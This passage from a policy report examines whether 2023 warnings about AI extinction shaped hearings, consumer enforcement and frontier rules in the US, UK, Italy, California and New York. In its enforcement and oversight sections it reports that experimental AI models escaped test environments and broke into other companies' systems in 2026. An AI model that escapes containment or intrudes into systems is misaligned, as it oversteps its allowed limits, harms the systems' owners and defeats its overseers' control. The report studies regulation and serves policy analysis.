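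The senators' statements are mixed evidence on whether warnings about AI prompted the hearing. Hawley said it could not have happened a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness", which in effect credits ChatGPT. In the statement that Fortune (2023) quoted, he named elections, jobs and security as the stakes. Blumenthal told Altman that the subcommittee had invited him because he was frank about the pitfalls. The warnings probably helped to decide who testified, but they had much less influence over the questions.

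In July the Judiciary Committee held its fifth AI hearing of the year, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* (2023). By then Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced their first AI bill, which would deny AI companies the protection of Section 230 so that people could sue them over privacy, safety and harm to children. Blumenthal said they had based it on what witnesses told them at the earlier hearings. This is the best evidence in the transcripts of redirection toward near-term harms, because Altman had asked the Senate for licences and tests, and the first bill that followed dealt with lawsuits over ordinary harms.

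The witnesses discussed Section 230 because senators asked about it, and the senators asked because they had been angry about it since long before GPT-4. Blumenthal and Hawley did not drop licensing, and in July Blumenthal still listed it among the rules he wanted, along with outside audits and limits on AI in nuclear warfare. The liability bill was the quickest to write because it only had to remove a protection from an existing law.

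The hearings give less support to the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from near-term harms. Senators who heard about extinction and bioweapons went on asking about elections, scams, musicians and children, sometimes within the same minute. This is partly due to the choice of committee, since a panel responsible for privacy will ask about privacy whatever the witnesses fear, and a defence or intelligence panel might have spent longer on weapons. Transcripts also can't show whether a hearing displaced others. Within the hearings, though, catastrophic risk was usually the subject short of time, and it got the most attention when a witness or company offered something specific. Blumenthal asked his most detailed questions about it after Amodei had described a mechanism, a date and a test, and Crane asked about destruction after Anthropic had withheld a particular model.

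## Why did regulators act on consumer harms, and did the warnings prompt them?

A senator can ask about both cloned voices and engineered viruses, but an enforcement agency has to find a law that somebody may have broken. Since the spring of 2023, American and Italian officials have taken many enforcement actions over AI, mostly under laws older than ChatGPT. The table lists their main actions up to late 2026 and what came before each one.

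The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's privacy law. Section 5 of the FTC Act, which the FTC used against Rite Aid, is a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Section 6(b) lets the agency demand information from companies for a study, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing.

| Date | Action | Legal power | Harm alleged | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
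| 30 March 2023 | Italy orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | GDPR | Collecting data without a legal basis, false information about people, no age checks | Data leak on 20 March |
| 25 April 2023 | Four US agencies issue a joint statement | Existing civil rights and consumer laws | Bias and other harms from automated systems | Growing use of such systems |
| July 2023 | FTC investigates OpenAI | Section 5 | Poor data security, damage to people's reputations | None announced, but a complaint arrived in March |
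| 8 February 2024 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules on AI voices in robocalls | Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 | Fraud and deception of voters | Calls imitating President Biden |
| 25 September 2024 | FTC's "Operation AI Comply" | Section 5 | False claims about AI products, a tool for writing fake reviews | Companies' advertising and customers' losses |
| 11 September 2025 | FTC inquiry into companion chatbots | Section 6(b) | Effects on children and teenagers | Reports of harm to young users |
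| January 2026 | Kentucky sues the chatbot company Character.AI | State consumer and privacy law | Harm to children | Reports of harm to young users |
| 1 June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman | State consumer law and public nuisance | Suicides, help to killers, false claims of safety | Deaths, and lawsuits by families |
| 3 August 2026 | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | State consumer and privacy law | Computer intrusion by an experimental model | Security incident in July |
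| Summer 2026, with subpoenas on 14 October | FTC investigates OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Section 5 | Possible unfair or deceptive conduct | Safety incidents |
| 14 October 2026 | Seven states sue OpenAI | State consumer law | Harm to children, misleading safety claims, hacking by AI agents | Deaths, and the July incident |

### Leaks, complaints and scams

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted first. According to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023), a leak on 20 March exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the authority's president issued the order against ChatGPT alone, as an emergency measure, and his colleagues ratified it on 8 April, as Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) records.

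The pause letter came out eight days before the Garante's order, and Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, remarked on the coincidence. But the Garante's objections were about privacy and children. Its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists, among others, false information about real people and the lack of any age filter on a service for users over 13. The Garante had blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, on 2 February 2023, seven weeks before the letter. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, place the order after months of heavy media coverage of ChatGPT, which the letter had added to. The letter may therefore have made the Garante hurry, but the Garante would very probably have acted without it.

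OpenAI made changes and restored the service in Italy at the end of April 2023. The Garante fined it €15 million on 2 November 2024. The alleged violations included failing to report the leak and failing to run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered (Court of Rome, 2026). The court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land, a trade news site, explains that the ruling was based almost entirely on the procedural question of which country's regulator had authority over the company.

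In the United States, the heads of the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department's civil rights division signed the April 2023 statement. Hunton Andrews Kurth, a law firm, summarises it as a commitment to enforce the laws each agency already had. The CFPB added that it would publish a paper on banks' chatbots that spring. Both came a month before company heads signed the extinction statement. Enforcement against AI discrimination later weakened for a reason unrelated to extinction. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that disadvantage a group without deliberate bias, which include many complaints about biased software.

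The FTC's 2023 investigation of OpenAI at first looks like the best candidate for redirection, because the agency's demand for records leaked on 13 July, six weeks after the extinction statement. ArentFox Schiff's *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View* explains that such a demand is a kind of subpoena issued before any lawsuit. According to Mintz (2023), another law firm, the FTC's questions come down to whether OpenAI had unfair or deceptive privacy and security practices and whether its products harmed consumers in other ways, including by damaging their reputations. The FTC also asked about the March leak that had alarmed the Garante.

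The Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed the pause letter, had asked for an investigation much earlier, in a complaint filed on 30 March 2023. It added to the complaint on 10 July, and LexBlog also mentions several class actions in the weeks before the demand. The FTC's investigation appears to have produced neither a lawsuit nor a settlement by the time the agency opened a new one into OpenAI in 2026.

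The FCC, which regulates telephones and broadcasting, had an even clearer trigger. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. On 8 February the FCC ruled that AI-made voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. It later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million. The FCC had been asking the public about AI and robocalls since November 2023, so the New Hampshire calls sped up work it had already begun. A June 2025 Supreme Court decision made the ruling easier to challenge, because trial judges no longer have to follow the FCC's reading of the act.

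Operation AI Comply consisted of five cases. Three were against businesses that sold supposedly AI-powered ways to get rich from online shops. The fourth was against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and paid $193,000 to settle. The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce detailed customer reviews that no customer had written. An FTC staff lawyer had cautioned companies about exaggerated AI claims in February 2023, before either of that year's warnings of catastrophic risk, and the first four cases are close to what he described.

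The Rytr case was the most contentious. Andrew Ferguson, then one of two Republican commissioners, objected that a tool is not illegal merely because somebody might use it for fraud. He became chair in January 2025, and the FTC set aside the Rytr order that December. His objection would apply equally to a model that might help somebody make a weapon.

### Children, and models that escape

By 2025, regulators were most active on harms to children. The FTC sent Section 6(b) demands to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, 16 days after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. Such inquiries normally end in a report, but staff can use the findings to open a case. State attorneys general, who are mostly elected and enforce their own consumer laws, went further. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes Kentucky's complaint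 as a template that other states could adapt. In the same month, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, take stronger action against nonconsensual sexual images of people made with its chatbot, Grok.

Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI is the most detailed of these cases. The state describes studies of teenagers' dependence on chatbots, the Raine case, and a shooting at Florida State University whose perpetrator had consulted ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). It argues that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was not.

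These suits continue a campaign that the attorneys general were already running against social media. In August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to teenagers, which resolved claims by nearly every state, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Child-safety enforcement grew strongly in social media without extinction warnings, so it would probably have reached chatbots without them too.

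In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company's systems. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked the company to stop such tests until it could show it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

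Seven states sued OpenAI on 14 October, and five of them had signed the August letter. Their suits cover both harm to children and the behaviour of runaway models, and the states allege that OpenAI misled people about its safety testing. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic the same day. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing material and privacy policies. The FTC has described its purpose only as looking into potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

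Officials applied laws written for false advertising to a problem that looks like an early, small case of losing control of AI. Near-term enforcement moved towards frontier risk, the opposite of the shift described in the redirection claim, so this is neither redirection nor distraction in the usual sense.

### Were the warnings the cause?

Only the Italian order and the joint statement came before the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, but several of the later actions had earlier origins. The complaint behind the FTC's first investigation of OpenAI dates from March 2023, and the agency was already using Section 5 against AI before then. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial recognition software trained on customers' pictures, and in 2022 it required the diet company WW to delete algorithms built on children's data. The FTC therefore had these powers, and had recently used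 them, before the extinction statement was published.

The warnings do not appear to have triggered most of the regulatory actions taken after May 2023. A fake call from Biden, a teenager's suicide or a break-in by an AI agent is enough to explain each action. When officials gave a reason, they cited one of these events or the law itself. The warnings could still have made agencies act a little faster or more boldly, and counting cases cannot rule that out.

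In 2026, warnings and incidents came close together. The best-known warnings, by Jacob Coxon, Amodei and Altman, date from September, a month after the states' letter. The FTC confirmed its investigation on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed an accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). But the agency had opened the investigation in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, so the September warnings probably didn't prompt it, though they may have affected the decision to make it public.

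### Officials who did mention extinction

Two states have raised the risk of human extinction in consumer cases. Florida's lawyers quote a blog post from February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, in which Altman described how a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity while pursuing some unrelated goal. They use it in a part of the complaint about his character, as a sign that he knew how dangerous his project could be. The harms Florida wants remedied are suicides, violence, addiction and data collection.

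Idaho went further in October 2026. Its complaint lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the public's injuries, alongside deaths and cyberattacks, the Associated Press reports. This is the clearest case of an enforcer citing catastrophe as a reason to act, though Idaho had already signed the August letter about the July incident. In both cases, fear of catastrophe strengthens a complaint that rests mainly on deaths and deception, much as the redirection claim predicts. Neither case shows that the state would have left OpenAI alone without that fear.

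Florida's tactic may also discourage executives from warning about risks, because company lawyers will want them to say less if prosecutors can use an old warning to show that the company knew its product was dangerous.

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to January 2025, appears to fit the claim that warnings of catastrophe turn regulators toward near-term harms better than any other official. In the autumn of 2023, on The New York Times' podcast *Hard Fork*, she put the chance that AI would end in catastrophe at about 15%. Her agency's cases were about privacy, fake reviews and false advertising.

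The order of events, though, suggests that the warnings were not the cause. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that Khan had stated her intention to use existing consumer law on generative AI before the OpenAI investigation. She signed the joint statement in April 2023, and her essay in The New York Times on 3 May dealt with monopoly, fraud, privacy and discrimination. She had therefore chosen her approach before the company heads signed their warning. Her 15% estimate suggests that an official can be seriously worried about catastrophe and still spend her time on the harms her statute covers. If anyone at the FTC set extinction aside, the agency's legal powers explain that better than indifference does.

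### Why consumer law reaches a chatbot but not a catastrophe

To win a deception case, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that it mattered to their choices. DoNotPay was a good target because it promised the work of a lawyer and, the FTC alleged, had never tested whether its product could do that work. Customers paid because of the promise. A chief executive who tells the public that AI could kill everyone is not hiding that danger, so deception law is of little use against it.

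To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. It does not have to show that the company lied. State laws often use a similar test. Florida's lawyers go through these elements three times in the first 39 pages of their complaint, for unreliable answers, violence and the decline of users' thinking skills, and cite studies or named victims each time.

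Human extinction would be a substantial injury that nobody could avoid, so the hard parts of applying the FTC's unfairness test would be showing that extinction is "likely" and weighing the risk against the benefits. The FTC has sometimes interpreted "likely" broadly. In 1984 it found that International Harvester had acted unfairly by not telling farmers that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. There had been only about a dozen known injuries among more than a million machines, but one was fatal, and a warning would have been cheap. In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records, the commission said that a practice could be unfair if the possible injury was large, even when its probability was low.

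That reasoning is very close to what people worried about AI catastrophe would want from a regulator, and it resembles the emergency-room approach that Price recommends. But a federal appeals court suspended the LabMD order because it doubted that "likely" could cover something with a low likelihood. In 2018 it threw the order out on the separate ground that the FTC had told the company to have reasonable security without telling it what to do. An FTC lawyer who wanted to stop the training of a frontier model as an unfair practice would face both problems, because no court has evidence from which to calculate the probability of extinction and nobody can yet specify exactly which precautions would be enough.

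The FTC's other powers are no better suited to catastrophic risk. It can write general rules under Section 5 only where it has reason to believe that a harmful practice is widespread, and a catastrophe that has never happened can't meet that condition. It usually cannot impose a fine for a first violation of Section 5, and it cannot license a model or order tests of every developer's systems before release. The law also protects consumers, and an experimental model that stays inside a laboratory has no consumers. The July 2026 incident therefore fits consumer law poorly, so the states concentrate on what OpenAI told the public about its testing.

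The only solid connection between deception law and catastrophic risk is the promises developers make. A developer that publishes a safety plan and ignores it may have deceived its customers, even if nobody was hurt. This gives agencies some power over frontier developers without a new statute. But it also gives an advantage to companies that promise little, unless a law such as SB 53 makes them publish a plan.

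### Do consumer cases help frontier oversight or use up its resources?

The strongest argument that such cases help is that they give regulators access to records. The FTC's 2023 demand to OpenAI was 20 pages long, according to Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023), whereas those of October 2026 were more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that on 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its policies on safe testing, its records of earlier intrusions and any concerns its staff had raised. SB 53 gives California officials a periodic summary of a developer's internal risks, but a subpoena can get the underlying documents.

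However, the FTC must keep most of what it collects confidential, and it can ask only for material relevant to a possible violation. A lawyer looking for misleading marketing may also fail to recognize a dangerous test result in the documents. Still, Anthropic told prospective investors that the consumer protection investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

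Precedent is a limited benefit of these actions. The Italian fine and the Rytr order no longer stand, and the FCC's ruling no longer binds trial judges. The surviving settlements concern small companies that made ordinary false claims, and they do not cover how a frontier developer should test or contain a model.

The opposing worry is that the cases use up scarce staff and political will. The staffing concern has some force at the FTC, which covers industries ranging from funeral homes to pharmacies. In May 2025 Ferguson told Congress that he planned to shrink the agency from about 1,300 people to about 1,100. Investigating two large AI companies must take lawyers from other work, but that work is more likely to be other fraud cases than frontier oversight, because the federal government's specialists in testing models have worked at the Commerce Department, on a different budget. Consumer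 protection and frontier oversight would compete for people only if Congress gave both to the same agency, or if both needed engineers from the same small pool.

Political will is harder to measure. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, responded to Florida's suit by stressing that "No law has an AI exemption." Opponents of frontier rules could use that line to argue that existing law is enough, but EPIC was urging more enforcement, not opposing new laws. Sceptics of regulation have also attacked the existing powers. In September 2023 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained in a letter to Khan that the FTC was planning to police AI aggressively without explicit permission from Congress. Anyone who thinks the FTC has no authority over AI can't consistently argue that its authority makes new rules unnecessary.

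State enforcers have helped protect frontier rules, perhaps without meaning to. Bloomberg Government reports that in November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to impose a moratorium on state AI laws. Their chatbot cases gave them a practical reason to object, and a broad moratorium could have blocked SB 53 along with laws on chatbots and children. This is better evidence of help than anything in the settlements, because the officials put political effort into preserving state AI laws, which frontier oversight also needs.

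The most serious downside may be that developers become less candid. OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported incidents in which their AI agents left test environments and attacked other systems, and subpoenas and lawsuits followed. Frontier oversight depends on hearing about failures early, but a company that expects every disclosure to become evidence in a consumer case has a reason to write less down and report only what the law requires. Aviation regulators often address this problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes, while a laboratory that tells the FTC about a runaway model has no equivalent protection.

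A settlement in one of these cases could still come close to frontier oversight. When the FTC settles a data security case, it commonly requires the company to run a security programme and pay for outside assessments every two years for 20 years. It could ask for the same measures for containing experimental models, as long as the terms were specific enough to survive the objection in LabMD. The settlement would bind only the company that signed it, and a later commission could set it aside, as Ferguson's commission did with the Rytr order.

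## What became of the rules for frontier models proposed after the 2023 warnings?

Consumer agencies could open AI cases in 2023 under existing statutes, but frontier oversight had to start from almost nothing. California, New York and the EU have since passed statutes on frontier models. The US federal government repealed its main measure within 15 months, and the UK government promised a law but had not introduced one by the end of 2025.

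### The executive order of October 2023

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the company heads signed their statement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), addressed catastrophic risk mainly by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

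Companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected a model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it), and the results of its safety tests. These included any tests of whether the model could make biological weapons easier to build, find flaws in software or copy itself. Altman had recommended a self-copying test to the Senate that May. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

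The reporting duty gave officials no power to block a model or make a company test it. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about a fifth of the threshold, so the duty probably did not apply to any model on sale when Biden signed the executive order.

Much of the rest of the order dealt with near-term harms. The labor secretary had to write guidance on bias in hiring by federal contractors and on pay for workers monitored by AI. The housing secretary had to explain how fair-housing law applies to software that screens tenants, and the Attorney General had to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. Biden could only encourage independent agencies to act. He encouraged the FCC to fight AI robocalls, and it opened an inquiry into them the next month, though it had probably already planned to.

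The order's opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security, but does not mention extinction. Joy Buolamwini, who had complained that talk of extinction diverts money and legislators' attention, called the order "quite comprehensive".

The order is a clear example of spillover, at least on paper, since it added both frontier oversight and a long list of near-term tasks. The warnings probably had more influence on the frontier part. Biden's staff had published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and the order builds on it, so some of the civil rights provisions would likely have come anyway. Nothing as specific as the reporting duty had appeared before the warnings. The warnings were not the only influence, though. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated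 Press that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to the president's worries.

### The reporting rule that the government never finished

Biden's lawyers based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Bullock (2024) explains in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that one section lets the president demand information needed to administer the act. The government had mostly used that section for one-off surveys of particular industries, including AI in 1994.

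The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, close to the order's 90-day deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would require companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. They would have 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions and could face civil or criminal penalties if they refused.

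Because the statute concerns defence production, the bureau justified the rule on those grounds. It discussed aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software, and said it needed the information partly to decide whether to stimulate the development of powerful models. It listed the danger that hostile states or terrorists would use such models to make weapons last among its four main reasons. Limited legal power therefore shapes frontier oversight as well as consumer enforcement, since officials who wanted safety information had to ask for it as part of a survey of the defence industry.

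Bullock thought the reporting rule might be the most significant AI regulation the United States had yet proposed, and noted that the press had hardly covered it. The companies didn't resist much. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of four times, and OpenAI wanted standardised questions and limits on how officials used the answers. The main legal objection came from Republican officials and libertarians, who said Biden was using an emergency law in peacetime. Bullock considered that objection weak, but warned that the next president could scrap the rule.

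Lack of time held this rule back, since the comment period closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Lack of public attention was not the obstacle, because the rule got as far as it did with almost none.

### Repeal

Soon after Biden signed the order, Donald Trump promised to repeal it, and Republicans repeated the promise in their July 2024 platform (Fortune, 2024). They complained that the order held back innovation and that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The first complaint could apply to the reporting duty, but the second can only refer to the civil rights provisions. Fortune noted that AI was not yet a top concern for voters, so the order was repealed because of an election that voters decided on other issues.

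Trump repealed Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 rescinded measures, between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the preamble, Trump criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI.

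Three days later Trump signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to sustain "global AI dominance". It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. The reporting rule was still on the bureau's agenda that autumn, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). But the same agenda lists rules the bureau had already issued, so the entry is poor evidence that anyone meant to finish the rule.

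Congress had passed no rules for frontier models that would survive the change of president. Blumenthal and Hawley published a licensing plan in September 2023. In 2024 four senators from both parties, led by Mitt Romney, proposed a framework for extreme risks, warning that advanced AI could one day help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). Neither plan became law. In May 2025, though, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

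So the federal government moved from spillover in 2023 to something close to the redirection cell in 2025, with frontier rules gone and one near-term harm newly criminal. The redirection claim doesn't explain the move. Trump also abandoned the near-term provisions on discrimination, so officials were not dropping catastrophic risk to concentrate on present harms in general. A change of government and a wish to stay ahead of China are enough to account for the repeal. (An executive order of June 2026 brought back some similar tasks, on a voluntary basis.)

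### Bletchley and the two institutes

Two days after Biden signed his order, the British government opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration there. As Wasil and Durgin quote it, the signatories agreed that "Particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI", from deliberate misuse or from problems in controlling a model. They promised to cooperate, but the declaration was not binding.

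The summit's more durable result was a new kind of public body. Britain had announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023, a month before the company heads' statement. At the summit the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, whose engineers would test the most capable models. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before and after release. Neither institute could compel a company to cooperate.

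The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February. Ministers said that it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Its original aim, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, was to lead an "inclusive, international network on the science of AI safety". The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, now told it to test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine rival countries' models, and resist foreign regulation he considered burdensome.

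Neither change looks like a turn toward near-term harms, because both bodies kept working on weapons and hacking while the British one dropped its work on bias. The changes don't fit the critics' claim of distraction from near-term harms either, because the British institute also took on fraud and child abuse. Ministers were separating security and crime from fairness, and both categories include near-term harms.

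Britain's Labour Party won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. By the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, but Parliament had made it a crime to create sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. Britain fits the spillover cell under the definition used here, which counts voluntary testing as frontier oversight. It would fit the redirection cell if only statutes counted.

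The most likely reason the bill has not appeared is that the new government wanted economic growth and American goodwill. Three days before it renamed the institute, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the next major AI summit, in Paris. The US government was by then openly hostile to AI regulation, and a British law on frontier models would have applied almost entirely to American companies.

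### California says no to one bill and yes to many

California is a better test than Washington or London because the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on bills about both catastrophic risk and near-term harms two years in a row.

California's Senate Bill 1047, written by state senator Scott Wiener, targeted "critical harms", including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction (Gluck 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). It would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut the model down. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 (JURIST 2024, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*). OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it.

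Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), was that the bill regulated models by size and cost. This could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and he worried about harming innovation in a state that is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

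Newsom's point about size is reasonable, and supporters of frontier rules accept that computing power is a crude measure of danger. His objection about settings is weaker, because he was in effect judging a bill about catastrophe by a standard suited to discrimination and privacy. The harm from hiring software depends on who relies on it and for what, so it makes sense to ask where it is used. That question makes little sense for a model that can help somebody design a pathogen, because the model is dangerous whether a hobbyist or a hospital has it.

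Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill but wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and announced that he had asked experts to help the state develop safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

In the same message he pointed out that he had signed "over a dozen bills regulating specific, known risks" from AI in the previous 30 days. California Compute, a website on the state's AI policy, counts 17. They include three on election content, others on sexual deepfakes, digital copies of performers and personal data, and a requirement for doctors to supervise insurers' use of AI to refuse care. The count of 17 slightly overstates how many regulate specific risks, because the governor's list also included a bill on teaching AI literacy in schools and another that only defined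 "artificial intelligence". A federal judge struck down two of the three election laws in August 2025.

On these figures, California in 2024 belongs in the redirection cell. An official citing near-term action as a reason to reject frontier rules would link the two halves of the redirection claim. Newsom's veto message comes close, but in it he offered the signed bills as proof that he took AI seriously, not as a reason SB 1047 was unnecessary. The bills may have made the veto easier to defend, but we can't know whether he would have signed SB 1047 without them.

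The legislature passed SB 1047 and the other bills in the same session, and a governor needs little time to sign one more, so scarce legislative time did not cause the veto. Wiener denied that his bill dealt with remote dangers. He told KQED that it addressed harms "people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down an electric grid.

### What changed in 2025

Exactly a year after the veto, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener. Two weeks later he signed SB 243, on companion chatbots. The two frontier bills share a threshold and an author, but little else:

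| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on developers earning over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | Publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents |
| Could it stop a release? | Yes, if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | No |
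| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |

For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 caps the penalty for any single violation at $1 million. Newsom rejected SB 1047 and accepted SB 53, but his apparent change of mind partly reflects the legislature sending him a bill with much lower penalties.

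SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to a machine where someone might reasonably think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a child, they must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People injured by a violation can sue. The state senate was considering the bill months before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, though his case added to the pressure to pass it.

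The same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children and chatbots, AB 1064, because he thought it might amount to banning the products for minors. He also vetoed SB 7, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers. Over the two years, on both catastrophic risk and children's safety, he signed the lighter bill and vetoed the stricter one. Cost to companies predicts his decisions better than the type of harm, catastrophic or near-term.

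At least three other things had changed. The expert group Newsom set up after the veto had reported in June 2025 and recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53. The federal government had also pulled back from AI safety. In 2024 Newsom could refer to work by the US AI Safety Institute, and he wrote that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress did not act. By September 2025 Biden's order was gone, the institute's mission had changed and Congress had still not acted. Newsom had also become one of Trump's most prominent opponents and a likely presidential candidate, so a law that Washington disliked might have suited him, although that is a guess about his motives.

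California therefore moved from the redirection cell to the spillover cell in a year. It signed some 17 AI bills in 2024 and a frontier law straight afterwards, which counts against the theory that near-term action uses up the will to regulate frontier models. The warnings still mattered. Newsom credited SB 1047 with "magnifying the conversation" about threats from AI, and the group he appointed because of that bill laid the groundwork for the frontier law. But the law grew out of a failed bill, a committee of academics and a federal retreat, and is hard to trace to company heads' speeches about extinction.

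### New York follows

New York regulated companion chatbots before frontier models. A law in its May 2025 budget requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. It took effect that November. In June 2025 the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The act covered the largest developers and, in its original form, would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

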